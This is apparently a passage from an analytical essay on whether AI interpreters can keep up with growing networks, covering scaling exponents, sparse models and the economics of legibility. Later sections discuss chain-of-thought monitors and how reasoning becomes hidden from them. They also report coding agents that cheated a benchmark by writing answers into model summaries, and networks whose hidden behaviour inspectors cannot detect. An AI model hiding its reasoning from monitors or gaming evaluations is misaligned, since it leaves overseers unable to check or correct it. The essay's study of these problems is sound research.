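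*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes a much stronger claim than Rao. It compares language models with expert systems, programs built from explicit rules, and concludes that the valuable part of a language model is exactly the part that can't be explained. But the network that does clock arithmetic is useful for its task, and researchers have explained it. Expert systems were also limited to rules that people could find and write down, so their failures aren't evidence of what an AI could do with ten million rules. The same paper accepts that partial explanations have value, and Rao proves that an explanation can be much shorter if it has to cover only some inputs. In the ten-weight network, for example, neuron B never stores anything when the first number is positive, so an explanation of only those cases can leave out that half of the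 mechanism.

### Whether a network can read itself

People who doubt that an AI could understand itself sometimes argue that it would need room for a complete model of itself as well as everything else it does. The model would have to be as detailed as the whole network, yet smaller. A larger network could hold it, but understanding that network would take an even larger one, and so on.

The argument is right about what a network can hold in its activations at one moment. Each layer of Qwen3-8B passes on 4,096 numbers per word, which can't encode all 8 billion weights. But a network can keep its weights in a file, read a few at a time and write notes, just as a person can check a tax return that is too long to memorise. Programmers routinely use a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, to translate its own code.

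Using external memory takes time. Qwen3-8B would need about 50 years to trace its own processing of one word by writing out 8 billion multiplications, at 20 word fragments per multiplication and 100 fragments per second. An ordinary program could do the same arithmetic in seconds, so a sensible AI would run a copy of itself, record the computation, and study the recordings. It can read the file that stores its weights without changing them, and an AI that keeps learning can study a saved version.

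This answers the regress, but it doesn't guarantee understanding. Reading part by part works well if the notes on each part stay short and remain valid when the interpreter reaches the next. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which is encouraging. If the meaning of every part depended on all the others, the notes might grow as long as the network, and the AI would face the compression problem again. A person reading the same network would face it too, so self-reading adds no extra obstacle.

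### Predictions that a system can defy

There is a real limit on self-prediction, and it has nothing to do with size. Suppose that a predictor could always announce correctly whether any given system will answer "yes" or "no". Someone could then build a system that asks the predictor about itself and does the opposite:

1. If the predictor announces "yes", the system answers "no".
2. If the predictor announces "no", the system answers "yes".
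3. Either way the announcement is wrong, so a predictor that is always right can't exist.

This is a *diagonal argument*, like the one Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can always tell whether other programs will ever stop. It also applies when the predictor is part of the system, so a system that can act on predictions of its own outputs can't predict all of them correctly. More speed or intelligence doesn't help, because the system acts after the prediction is made.

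The limit is narrower than it may sound. A system that hears an announcement before it answers can respond in four ways:

| If told "yes" | If told "no" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "no" | Answers "yes" | Neither |
| Answers "yes" | Answers "no" | Both |
| Answers "yes" | Answers "yes" | "Yes" |
| Answers "no" | Answers "no" | "No" |

Only the contrary system in the first row makes every announcement false. An interpreter who knows that this row applies still knows exactly what the system will do after each possible announcement, but can't announce a correct answer to the system in advance.

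An interpreter can also withhold its prediction from the system, or run an exact copy of the system on the same input and read the copy's answer. Announcing a probability can work too. If a system that is given "*p* percent" answers "yes" with a probability of 100 − *p* percent, an announcement of 50 percent is correct. A system might also predict nearly all its own outputs correctly, since the argument implies only that it will sometimes fail.

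With a time limit added, the argument also rules out a general shortcut that always predicts a system's answer in far less time than the system takes. Shortcuts for particular systems are still possible. For example, anyone who understands the ten-weight network can predict its answers without multiplying anything.

None of these limits gives people an advantage over AI. A person who hears a forecast of what they will order for dinner can order something else, but psychologists can still study appetite.

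### Typical networks and approximate answers

The complexity results concern the worst case. Barceló and colleagues proved that the smallest change is hard to find by showing how to turn a known NP-complete puzzle into a network, so that finding the change would solve the puzzle. Ordinary training may never produce a network like that. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation, and Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Engineers already use such programs to solve very large logic puzzles from NP-complete families.

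Interpreters can also settle for a circuit that isn't the smallest. A *quasi-minimal* circuit performs the task and has at least one part it needs to do so. Adolfi and colleagues showed that a binary search, which halves the range of possibilities at each step, finds one quickly. With 442,368 neurons, it needs about 19 checks. The number of checks needed to make sure every remaining part is necessary can grow with the square of the number of neurons, which is about 196 billion for a network of this size. Even that wouldn't guarantee the smallest circuit, as the toy network shows.

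The fast search can give a poor result if it adds parts in a bad order. In the toy network, a search that adds parts in the order 1 to 6 finds that the first three parts work, then that part 1 works alone. It stops after those two checks with the best possible answer. In the reverse order, the first three, four and five parts all fail, so the search returns the whole network. A good guess about where to start helps more here than extra speed, and an AI with useful concepts might guess better than people do.

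Other methods approximate from the start. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that infers connections statistically. Its computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places compared, so doubling the places takes about four times as much. But most current methods find the circuit behind only one word of output, as Barez and colleagues point out, and they may miss other circuits that contribute to the same behaviour. Even if approximating one step takes little computation, a long plan can remain unexplained.

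An approximation can come with guarantees. Hadad and colleagues used programs called verifiers to find circuits in image networks and prove that each circuit agrees with the full network, within a set tolerance, for every input in a region around chosen examples. Circuits that had passed tests only on sampled inputs stopped agreeing with the full network after tiny changes to those inputs.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified how closely a sparse autoencoder matches the activations in one layer of GPT-2, even when someone replaces words with synonyms. Retraining an autoencoder for this purpose lowered the verifier's upper bound on the error by about 90 percent. These verifiers don't yet scale to a whole language model.

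Understanding typical cases isn't enough if the interpreter needs to rule out rare failures, and a network's maker may have tried to make it hard to interpret. Barceló and colleagues prove that networks can imitate any logic circuit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this implies that some networks can have behaviour that no efficient inspector can detect.

Supporting Salib's conclusion would require showing that ordinary training also produces networks this hard to explain. Trained weights are redundant and many neurons have one main function, which suggests that it usually doesn't. A method that uses such regularities could work on most trained networks and still fail on the ones in the proofs. No theorem described here prevents an AI from finding such a method.

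## Whether the target network outgrows its reader

A method that works on most trained networks could still fall behind, because each new generation of networks may take more work to explain than the last. AI interpreters will improve over the same generations, so the outcome depends on whether the work grows faster than their ability to do it.

### A model with two exponents

Suppose a target network has *N* weights and its workload grows as *N*^β. If β is 1, a network with four times as many weights takes four times as much work to explain, and if β is 0.5 it takes twice as much. Suppose also that an AI with *N* weights gets through this work at a rate that grows as *N*^γ. When an AI studies a network of its own size, the time it needs grows as

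*N*^β / *N*^γ = *N*^(β − γ)

If β is larger than γ, each generation takes longer than the one before to explain a copy of itself, and if γ is larger, it takes less time. The table shows what happens when an interpreter becomes 100 times as large, assuming β is 0.66 (an estimate explained below) and γ is 0.5 (a guess).

| Target network | Time grows as | Time after the interpreter grows 100-fold |
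|---|---|---|
| A fixed network | *N*^(−γ) | A tenth of what it was |
| A network of the interpreter's own size | *N*^(β − γ) | 2.1 times what it was |
| A successor 10 times the interpreter's size | 10^β × *N*^(β − γ) | 2.1 times what it was |

In any given generation, the successor takes 4.6 times as long to interpret as a network of the interpreter's own size. A successor only twice as large would take 1.6 times as long, so joshc's small steps reduce the extra time. They don't change whether the time rises from one generation to the next, because that depends on β − γ.

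People don't grow with the networks they study, so without AI tools their γ is zero. In the same example, the new network would take them 21 times as long as the old one. An AI could therefore find networks of its own generation harder to understand than those of the previous generation, and still find them far easier than people do.

In the model, understanding is a quantity of work that any interpreter would finish eventually. This leaves out the possibility that an interpreter never has a necessary idea. β may also differ between standards of understanding.

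### Neurons needed per word

The November 2026 study by inneratom-ai allows a rough estimate of β for one part of the work. It covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Following Tigges and colleagues, inneratom-ai set weak neurons to zero and counted how many neurons each model needs per word to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about 20-fold. The other three families of *dense* models, which run every neuron on every word, showed the same pattern:

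| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per word | Rise | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 0.43 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 0.24 |

The last column divides the logarithm of the rise in neurons needed per word by the logarithm of the growth in weights. For Gemma 3, that is log 20.5 / log 100, or 0.66. All four values are below 1, so the neurons needed per word grew more slowly than the number of weights.

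These exponents are rough because each depends on only two models, and the two Granite models differ only fourfold in size. They also depend on how one measures size. About 170 million of the smallest Gemma's 270 million weights store its vocabulary, and leaving out the vocabulary weights of both Gemma models lowers β to about 0.55. Design seems to matter too, since the Granite model with 2 billion weights needs more neurons per word than the OLMo model with 7 billion.

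The number of neurons also rose between two Granite mixture-of-experts models, mostly because the larger one has more layers. The experts' neurons in this type of model look unusually selective, but only on the words that the router sends them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same words in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent clarity in those models therefore comes from sorting the words, and an interpreter would still have to explain how the router sorts them.

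### What the count leaves out

A list of active neurons is only the start of an explanation. The same two Gemma models give very different values of β for other kinds of work:

| Work | Growth from smallest to largest Gemma 3 | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
| List the neurons needed for one word | 20.5-fold | 0.66 |
| Label every neuron in the network | 36-fold | 0.78 |
| Check every pair of neurons needed for one word | 420-fold | 1.31 |
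| Run one experiment on each neuron needed for one word | 2,050-fold in computation | 1.66 |

The last figure is so high because the computation needed to run a network is roughly proportional to its number of weights, so each experiment on the largest Gemma takes about 100 times as much computation. No sensible interpreter would check every pair, but even a method that skips most pairs could have a β above 1.

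The 2.9 percent allowance may also hide much of what a larger model has gained. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 2.52 for the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model and 2.36 for the 9-billion-weight one on the same web text. A 2.9 percent rise would take the larger model's loss to 2.43, erasing more than two-fifths of its lead. If Gemma 3 is similar, the neurons that inneratom-ai set to zero may include many that make the larger model better. An interpreter checking a successor most needs to understand its new abilities.

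Other evidence suggests that some neuron counts overstate the work of interpreting a model. *Neurons in Large Language Models* found that in some layers of a model with 66 billion weights, more than 70 percent of neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text. Larger models had more of these "dead" neurons. An interpreter could skip labelling them, but might miss one that fires only on untested text.

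Explaining one behaviour also takes far less work than explaining a whole network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits of neurons, such as one for subject-verb agreement, and found them about as compact as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. If a behaviour's circuit stays the same size as networks grow, β for that behaviour is close to zero.

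At the other extreme, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* assumes that a network learns separate skills and, for simplicity, that each takes up the same number of weights. If a skill takes a million weights, a network with 8 billion can learn about 8,000 skills and one with 80 billion about 80,000. Explaining them one by one would give a β of 1. Skills that share parts would take less work to explain.

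The tools used to interpret a network also have to grow with it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that larger target networks needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error when the number of features active at once was held fixed. Enlarging the autoencoder also reduced the error more slowly on larger targets.

### A clean part and a growing remainder

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how much of a network recurs in other networks. They ran the same set of about 10 million word fragments through two separately trained models and compared the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart, and called the matched neurons Rosetta neurons.

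The number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7, both in language models with up to 30 billion weights and in image models with up to 5 billion. At a power of 0.6, a network with 2 million neurons has about 10 times as many matched neurons as one with 40,000, but their share of the total is only about a fifth as large. Untrained networks showed no such trend, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain it.

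The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the others did not. In Pythia-6.9B, one matched neuron scored 0.98 out of 1 at picking out JavaScript functions from a mixed collection of code. An unmatched neuron that also fires on JavaScript scored 0.09, and choosing at random scored 0.06.

Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model of limited capacity. Keeping a feature separate from the others takes capacity, and a network's total capacity grows in proportion to its number of neurons. Training gives most of that capacity to the features that reduce the loss most, and the less useful ones stay mixed together. If the usefulness of the *r*-th best feature is proportional to *r*^(−*s*), the number of features separate enough to recur in other networks grows as the number of neurons raised to the power 1/*s*. If *s* is 2, for example, the tenth feature is a hundredth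 as useful as the first, and 100 times as many neurons yield only 10 times as many of these separate features.

On this account, the number of important features grows slowly, but an interpreter who needs a complete description must also explain a remainder that grows at least as fast as the total number of neurons. This account is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's estimate that 90 percent of poles have one main job. The disagreement may come partly from the measures used. For language models, Dravid and colleagues checked whether a neuron's output favours a few particular words, and a neuron with one clear job could fail that test. They describe their measures as proxies. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's figure.

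### How fast interpreters improve

Researchers know much less about γ. Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on one fixed network, and the more capable agents tended to find better features. This is some evidence about γ, but it isn't enough to calculate an exponent. The agents' overall scores ranged only from 50.3 to 65.8 out of 100, these scores don't measure the rate of work, and most of the agents' makers keep their models' sizes secret.

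*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports that larger interpreters were generally better at describing other models' activations in words, after training on several model families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Size doesn't always help, though, since a 70-billion-weight Llama explained a smaller model worse than a copy of that smaller model did.

The closest thing to a direct test of γ against β comes from Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, because each of their models interpreted itself:

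1. They asked a model to talk about a topic from Wikipedia, recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average over all topics.
2. They inserted the result into a new prompt that asked the same model what it meant. The model's weights stayed fixed, and training adjusted only a conversion step between the two prompts.
3. They counted a description as correct if the right topic was among the 100 that matched it best.

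Self-interpretation scores rose steadily from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-72B. Larger models might know more about the topics, so Pepper and colleagues also gave each model the topic's name and asked it to describe the topic without using that name. Scores for these descriptions levelled off at an intermediate model size, while the self-interpretation scores kept rising towards them. Without the trained conversion, every model scored below 2 percent.

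They also had two Llama models describe features from sparse autoencoders, then checked how often text written from a description made the feature fire. The 8-billion-weight model's descriptions of its own features succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for paraphrases of existing labels. For the 70-billion-weight model, the figures were 70 and 60 percent.

On these tasks, the interpreter improved faster than its own activations became harder to read. But the Qwen models were all tested on the same list of topics, one vector at a time, and a larger network also has more neurons and features to explain. The results are encouraging about how well a larger model can describe each part of itself, but they don't show whether it can describe all of the additional parts.

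Another weakness of the growth model is that it treats size as a stand-in for capability. An AI can improve through better training data, longer reasoning or better tools without gaining any weights. If its successors stay the same size, the interpreter gets better while the number of neurons to explain stays the same, which is the best case for an AI interpreter. But better training can also pack more into the same weights. Bakhtiarifard and Wilson's estimates of networks' complexity rose with the amount of training data.

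Longer reasoning also gives an interpreter more to explain. If a model like the largest Gemma writes 10,000 word fragments before it answers, the interpreter must account for 10,000 lists of about 286,000 neurons, or nearly 3 billion entries. The written reasoning may explain some of them, but only where it reflects what the network computed.

### Whether difficulty keeps pace with ability

In 1977, George Pugh credited his father, the physicist Emerson Pugh, with saying that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. In the growth model, this amounts to the claim that γ can never exceed β.

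A network's skill as an interpreter and the difficulty of explaining it may be connected, since whatever it learns may improve that skill and also adds something to explain. But the two effects needn't be equal. Learning statistics, for example, may add a few circuits to a network and help it interpret every experiment it runs, while memorising a thousand phone numbers makes it harder to describe completely without making it a better interpreter.

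The case for a high β is strongest for networks that redesign themselves. Today an interpreter studies a network that stays fixed. If a network kept changing its own structure, an explanation could be out of date before it was complete. For example, if a random tenth of the network changed every week, more than a third of an explanation would be obsolete after four weeks. If the network were also spread across many organisations, perhaps no interpreter would have all of its files.

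There are also reasons to expect such networks to stay legible. The parts of a network have to use one another's outputs, so training may favour a consistent format, which Shone and Dunlap found across most layers. Many advances in network design have also been simplifications. These arguments make it less likely that difficulty will grow very rapidly, but they don't establish how large β is.

Amodei describes a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". In April 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He hoped that limits on chip exports to China would give democracies a one- or two-year lead, part of which they could use to work on interpretability. Barez and colleagues likewise warn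 that the gap between what models do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

Amodei was mainly comparing AI's progress with that of human researchers, who already used AI to label features. As AI does more of this work, the two sides of the race become less separate, because a more capable model is also a better interpreter. The gap could still widen if γ were positive but smaller than β. Amodei adds that the race isn't all or nothing, since every advance in interpretability helps people find some problems.

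Philosophers and AI researchers have had a similar debate about whether AI could keep improving itself. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers examined the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next AI. If it brings less, progress may level off. For example, gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on never compound to more than about 21 percent. Yudkowsky replied to this kind of worry in 2013 by arguing that human evolution showed no sign of such steeply diminishing returns to better brains.

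In that debate, progress slows by itself if design gets harder faster than the designers improve. Falling behind in interpretability doesn't slow progress this way, because developers can train a larger network without understanding the current one. AI could therefore keep building successors that it understands less and less. It would stop only if someone insisted on an explanation first, and Salib expects an AI with its own goals to do so.

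### Many copies studying one network

If a network takes 36 times as much work to label, 36 times as many copies of an AI interpreter can finish in the same time, but each copy needs more computation as the interpreter grows. If both the interpreter and its target become 100 times as large, each copy and each experiment takes about 100 times as much computation, so labelling every neuron takes about 3,600 times as much.

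The computation needed for training grows even faster. Developers commonly increase the amount of training text in proportion to a network's size. When they do, a network 100 times as large takes 10,000 times as much computation to train. Labelling would then take almost two-thirds less computation relative to training, even if the larger interpreters worked no faster. Checking every pair of neurons needed for one word would take 42,000 times as much computation, or about four times as much relative to training.

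Copies also produce more results that someone has to judge, and Chenhao Tan warns that researchers don't yet have the tools to evaluate automated evaluators. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* is more hopeful because it expects that computers can verify progress in interpretability. But it warns that simple automation may help only with safety problems whose objectives people can specify well. In that case, more copies would raise γ for labelling but do little to show whether a successor has dangerous aims.

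### A weaker interpreter and a stronger target

An AI that has to check a successor may lack the successor's concepts as well as its speed. Chen and colleagues designed an experiment to compare models, but it also bears on this problem. They fitted a simple conversion between the activations of a small model and those of a larger one from the same family, then converted the larger model's activations into the small model's format and back. Anything the small model's format can't represent should be missing from the result.

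| Models | Small model's loss | Larger model's loss | Larger model's loss after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.81 |
| Pythia, 70 million and 160 million weights | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.29 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion and 9 billion weights | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.66 |

The larger GPT-2 kept nearly all of its lead over the smaller one, but the larger Gemma lost its entire lead and ended up worse than the smaller Gemma. In all three pairs, activations sent the other way, from the small model through the larger one's format and back, returned almost unchanged.

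The Gemma result suggests that a weaker interpreter that converts everything into its own format may miss much of what makes a target stronger. A more complicated conversion might lose less, and an interpreter can also write notes and run experiments. In *Plato's Key*, transfers from a larger language model to a smaller one worked, but only for facts that both models knew.

One way to limit the loss is a chain of AIs in which each checks a slightly stronger one. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled such chains in four games and estimated success rates between 9 and 52 percent at a fixed gap in general ability. The rates were lower when the systems were stronger. If one AI approves a network it has misunderstood, every later check depends on that mistake.

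### Reusing earlier explanations

An interpreter can usually build on what it knows about an earlier network. If all of that knowledge still held and β were 0.66, about 63 percent of the work on the new network would already be done with a predecessor half its size, and 22 percent with one a tenth its size.

Chen and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder from the smaller Pythia model as the starting point for one on the larger model. Training it to a high standard took 30 to 50 percent less computation than starting from scratch, even counting the computation used for the conversion. Without further training, transferred autoencoders worked poorly, leaving up to 42 percent of the variation in the larger Gemma model's activations unexplained.

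Some simpler tools did carry over directly. On the larger model, a classifier trained on the smaller Pythia's activations did about as well as one trained on the larger model's own activations. Directions that make Gemma answer in another language transferred well for some languages and badly for others.

Halving the work for every generation doesn't change either exponent, but it can offset a lot of growth if β and γ are close. With β at 0.66 and γ at 0.5, it offsets a 76-fold increase in size. For people working without AI, γ is zero, so it offsets less than a threefold increase.

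Labels from an earlier model may also become less useful as networks grow. Dravid and colleagues found that the share of neurons with a counterpart in another model falls with size. They compared models trained separately, and a successor trained from its predecessor's weights would probably have more neurons in common with it. Even then, an interpreter has to check the old labels, because a neuron that responded only to "Colorado" in one generation may also respond to tornadoes in the next.

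Explanations carried over from a smaller network are also least complete where the larger network differs most from it. Chen and colleagues point out that a transferred autoencoder can detect features only along directions that correspond to those in the smaller network. It misses any feature outside those directions until someone trains it further on the larger network.

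## Building networks that are easier to read

An interpreter that also designs networks can build ones that take less work to explain. In the growth model, a better design might cut the workload by a fixed factor, which would give interpreters more time, or it might lower β, which could determine whether they keep up at all.

Making a network easier to read sometimes takes almost no extra resources. Cammarata, for example, made InceptionV1's last layer readable without enlarging the network. A much more thorough attempt with language models required a great deal of extra resources.

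### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. (A *transformer* is the design behind most language models.) After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with hundreds of others, so concepts tend to stay in one place.

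Gao and colleagues then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it while they held everything else at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged a model's performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

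One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has nine connections:

1. *Detect.* Near the start of the network, a "detector" neuron fires on an opening quotation mark of either kind. A "type" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. *Look back.* When the text has to end, an attention head looks for the earlier position where the detector fired.
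3. *Copy.* The head copies the type neuron's value from that position. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

For example, suppose the opening mark gets a match score of 4 and five other words each get 0. The head divides its attention in proportion to *e* raised to each score, so the opening mark receives *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + 5), or 92 percent. If the type neuron is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head passes on 0.92 or −0.92.

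Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list within a list. That method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 words but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket averages over 10. Gao and colleagues found that the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation predicted a failure on inputs outside the original task, which is much better evidence of understanding than a good label.

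However, Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The task uses only 9 of the 41 connections between the main parts of the quotation circuit and the rest of the network. The other 32 may matter on other text.

Later work has addressed that gap. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses language models to explain single weights across all the training text instead of on one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. Neither paper makes the networks larger, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a larger version.

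### What sparsity costs

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because today's chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers. If training computation grows with the square of a network's size, the same computation could train an ordinary network 10 to 32 times as large. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

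In return, the developer gets circuits that are 16 times smaller. If the whole workload shrank by that much and β were 0.66, this would offset a 67-fold increase in network size for people working without AI. Assuming such a large reduction in workload is generous, because the 16-fold figure comes from simple tasks.

One result suggests that sparsity could do more than reduce the work of interpretation by a fixed amount. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a network but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. If this trend continued, more capable networks would take less work to explain. But they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

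A designer could also keep the ordinary network and train a separate sparse network to help explain it. Gao and colleagues connected the two with *bridges*, which convert one network's activations into the other's at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to output a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar change to a signal for colons had a weaker effect. They suggest training sparse networks only on the behaviour that matters most, such as deception, which would take far less computation than making a readable copy of the whole model.

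### Statistical models for an AI reader

Gao and colleagues wanted circuits that people could follow. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) set out in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* to build models for AI agents to read. Their statistical models predict a number from the columns of a table and are far simpler than language models.

Each statistical model prints a summary of itself, and GPT-4o has to answer questions from the summary alone. If the summary is

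*y* = 2.98*x*₀ + 1.97*x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ + 0.01

then a question might ask for the prediction when *x*₀ is 2 and the others are 0, which is 5.97. A harder question gives the output and asks for the input. In one example, GPT-4o failed a question of that kind even though the equation contained everything it needed.

A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, rewrote the program for the statistical model. It then saw how well the new version predicted on 65 datasets and how many of 43 questions GPT-4o answered correctly, and tried again, typically 50 to 200 times. Singh and colleagues held back another 157 questions. They ranked every model's predictions from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

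The best existing predictor, a neural network called TabPFN, ranked 0.16 for accuracy (lower is better), but GPT-4o could answer only 17 percent of the reserved questions about it. GPT-4o could answer 69 percent for ordinary linear regression, which ranked 0.60 or worse. HingeEBM, one of Claude Code's designs, ranked 0.19 and reached 71 percent, so it was about as legible as linear regression and almost as accurate as TabPFN.

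But HingeEBM's summary prints a single slope for each input while a more precise curve makes the predictions, so a reader who relies on the summary understands only an approximation of the model. In eight of ten leading designs, the agents had optimised the display separately from the predictor. The questions limit how far a summary can differ from the model, since many of the correct answers come from the model's real predictions. Some agents also cheated by writing the answers to the 43 questions into the summary, which the reserved questions exposed.

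Singh and colleagues gave the designs to four data-analysis agents, and a judge model compared the agents' work with that of human experts. Scores rose by 73 percent for the agent that gained most and by 8 percent for Codex, the strongest agent. Pointing the agents to packages designed for people helped little or not at all. Codex had less room to improve, but its smaller gain also fits the idea that better readers depend less on an easy-to-read format.

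Singh and colleagues did not test whether people could read the new models. I suspect people would manage well, because the agents mostly arrived at short equations, shallow decision trees and a small number of inputs, which people have long found helpful. AI and people probably still found the same models easy to read, because GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also struggles with long calculations.

A search that optimises for a stronger AI reader could produce equations that the AI understands but people can't. If an AI followed an equation with 10,000 terms as easily as GPT-4o follows one with five, the search would accept the longer equation whenever it predicted slightly better.

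### Reasoning that models no longer write out

Commercial pressure has lately pushed the other way, towards networks that reveal less. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), this text can be informative because a transformer processes each word in a fixed number of layers, and a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written word. If every layer could do one step, a network with 100 layers would have to write something down to finish a calculation of 1,000 steps in which each step depends on the one before.

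A network would not need to write out a 50-step calculation, and one that learns to do more in each layer can leave more steps unwritten. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Mythos may still write out its reasoning much of the time, even when it doesn't need to.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures something closer to everyday behaviour. A monitor model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about it, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score combines two rates:

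score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72. Astra's written reasoning scored lower on average across the tests than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. OpenAI attributes this mostly to shorter, less informative reasoning, which was sometimes empty.

The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained on some tasks. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers acknowledged such influences more often.

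Ordinary training can produce this decline without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer rewards a model with 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 0.0001 points per word, because generating words costs money. A model that is right 90 percent of the time after 2,000 words scores 0.70 on average. One that is right 88 percent of the time after 200 words scores 0.86, so training favours it. Even without the length penalty, rewarding right answers does nothing to keep the reasoning complete or readable.

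Network design can also move reasoning out of the text. OpenAI's Astra partly uses *recurrent depth*, in which a block of layers runs several times on its own output without writing any text. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that studies have found this technique can match ordinary transformers with 50 to 90 percent less computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the company had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several of those critics worried less about Astra than about rivals who might copy the technique and take it further.

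Recurrent depth gives an interpreter with white-box access fewer weights to study. Ten layers that run 20 times are as deep as 200 separate layers, with a twentieth of the weights, and software can still record every pass. But the same neuron may represent different things on different passes, as neuron A does in the ten-weight network.

### When legibility is worth the price

A designer should pay for legibility when the harm it prevents is worth more than it costs. If a legible design costs an extra *C*, and inspecting it lowers the probability of a disastrous flaw by *d*, then the designer should pay if

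*d* × (loss from the flaw) > *C*

Suppose an ordinary successor costs 1 unit to train and a sparse one costs 100. If inspecting the sparse one lowers the chance of a wrong goal from 10 to 1 percent, the sparse design is worth it only if a wrong goal would cause a loss of more than 1,100 units. If a better method cut the cost of training the sparse one to 2 units, that threshold would fall to just over 11.

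Salib's paper-clip AI might well accept the extra resources needed to make its successor sparse, since a successor with the wrong goal could undo everything it wants. An AI whose rivals are about to overtake it might not, because the delay adds to *C*. It could also look for a method that takes fewer resources than making the whole network sparse, such as writing some parts as ordinary code, training a sparse companion for the parts that set goals, or starting the successor from its own weights so that more of its old explanations still apply.

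Human developers can do most of this already. OpenAI released its sparse models and the code for viewing their circuits, but its best models are not sparse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving the ability to monitor written reasoning a core research goal, but the company released Astra even though that ability had declined. OpenAI says in the system card that it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways of showing that a model is aligned. It would be sacrificing performance for legibility if that limit ever forced it to hold back a better model.

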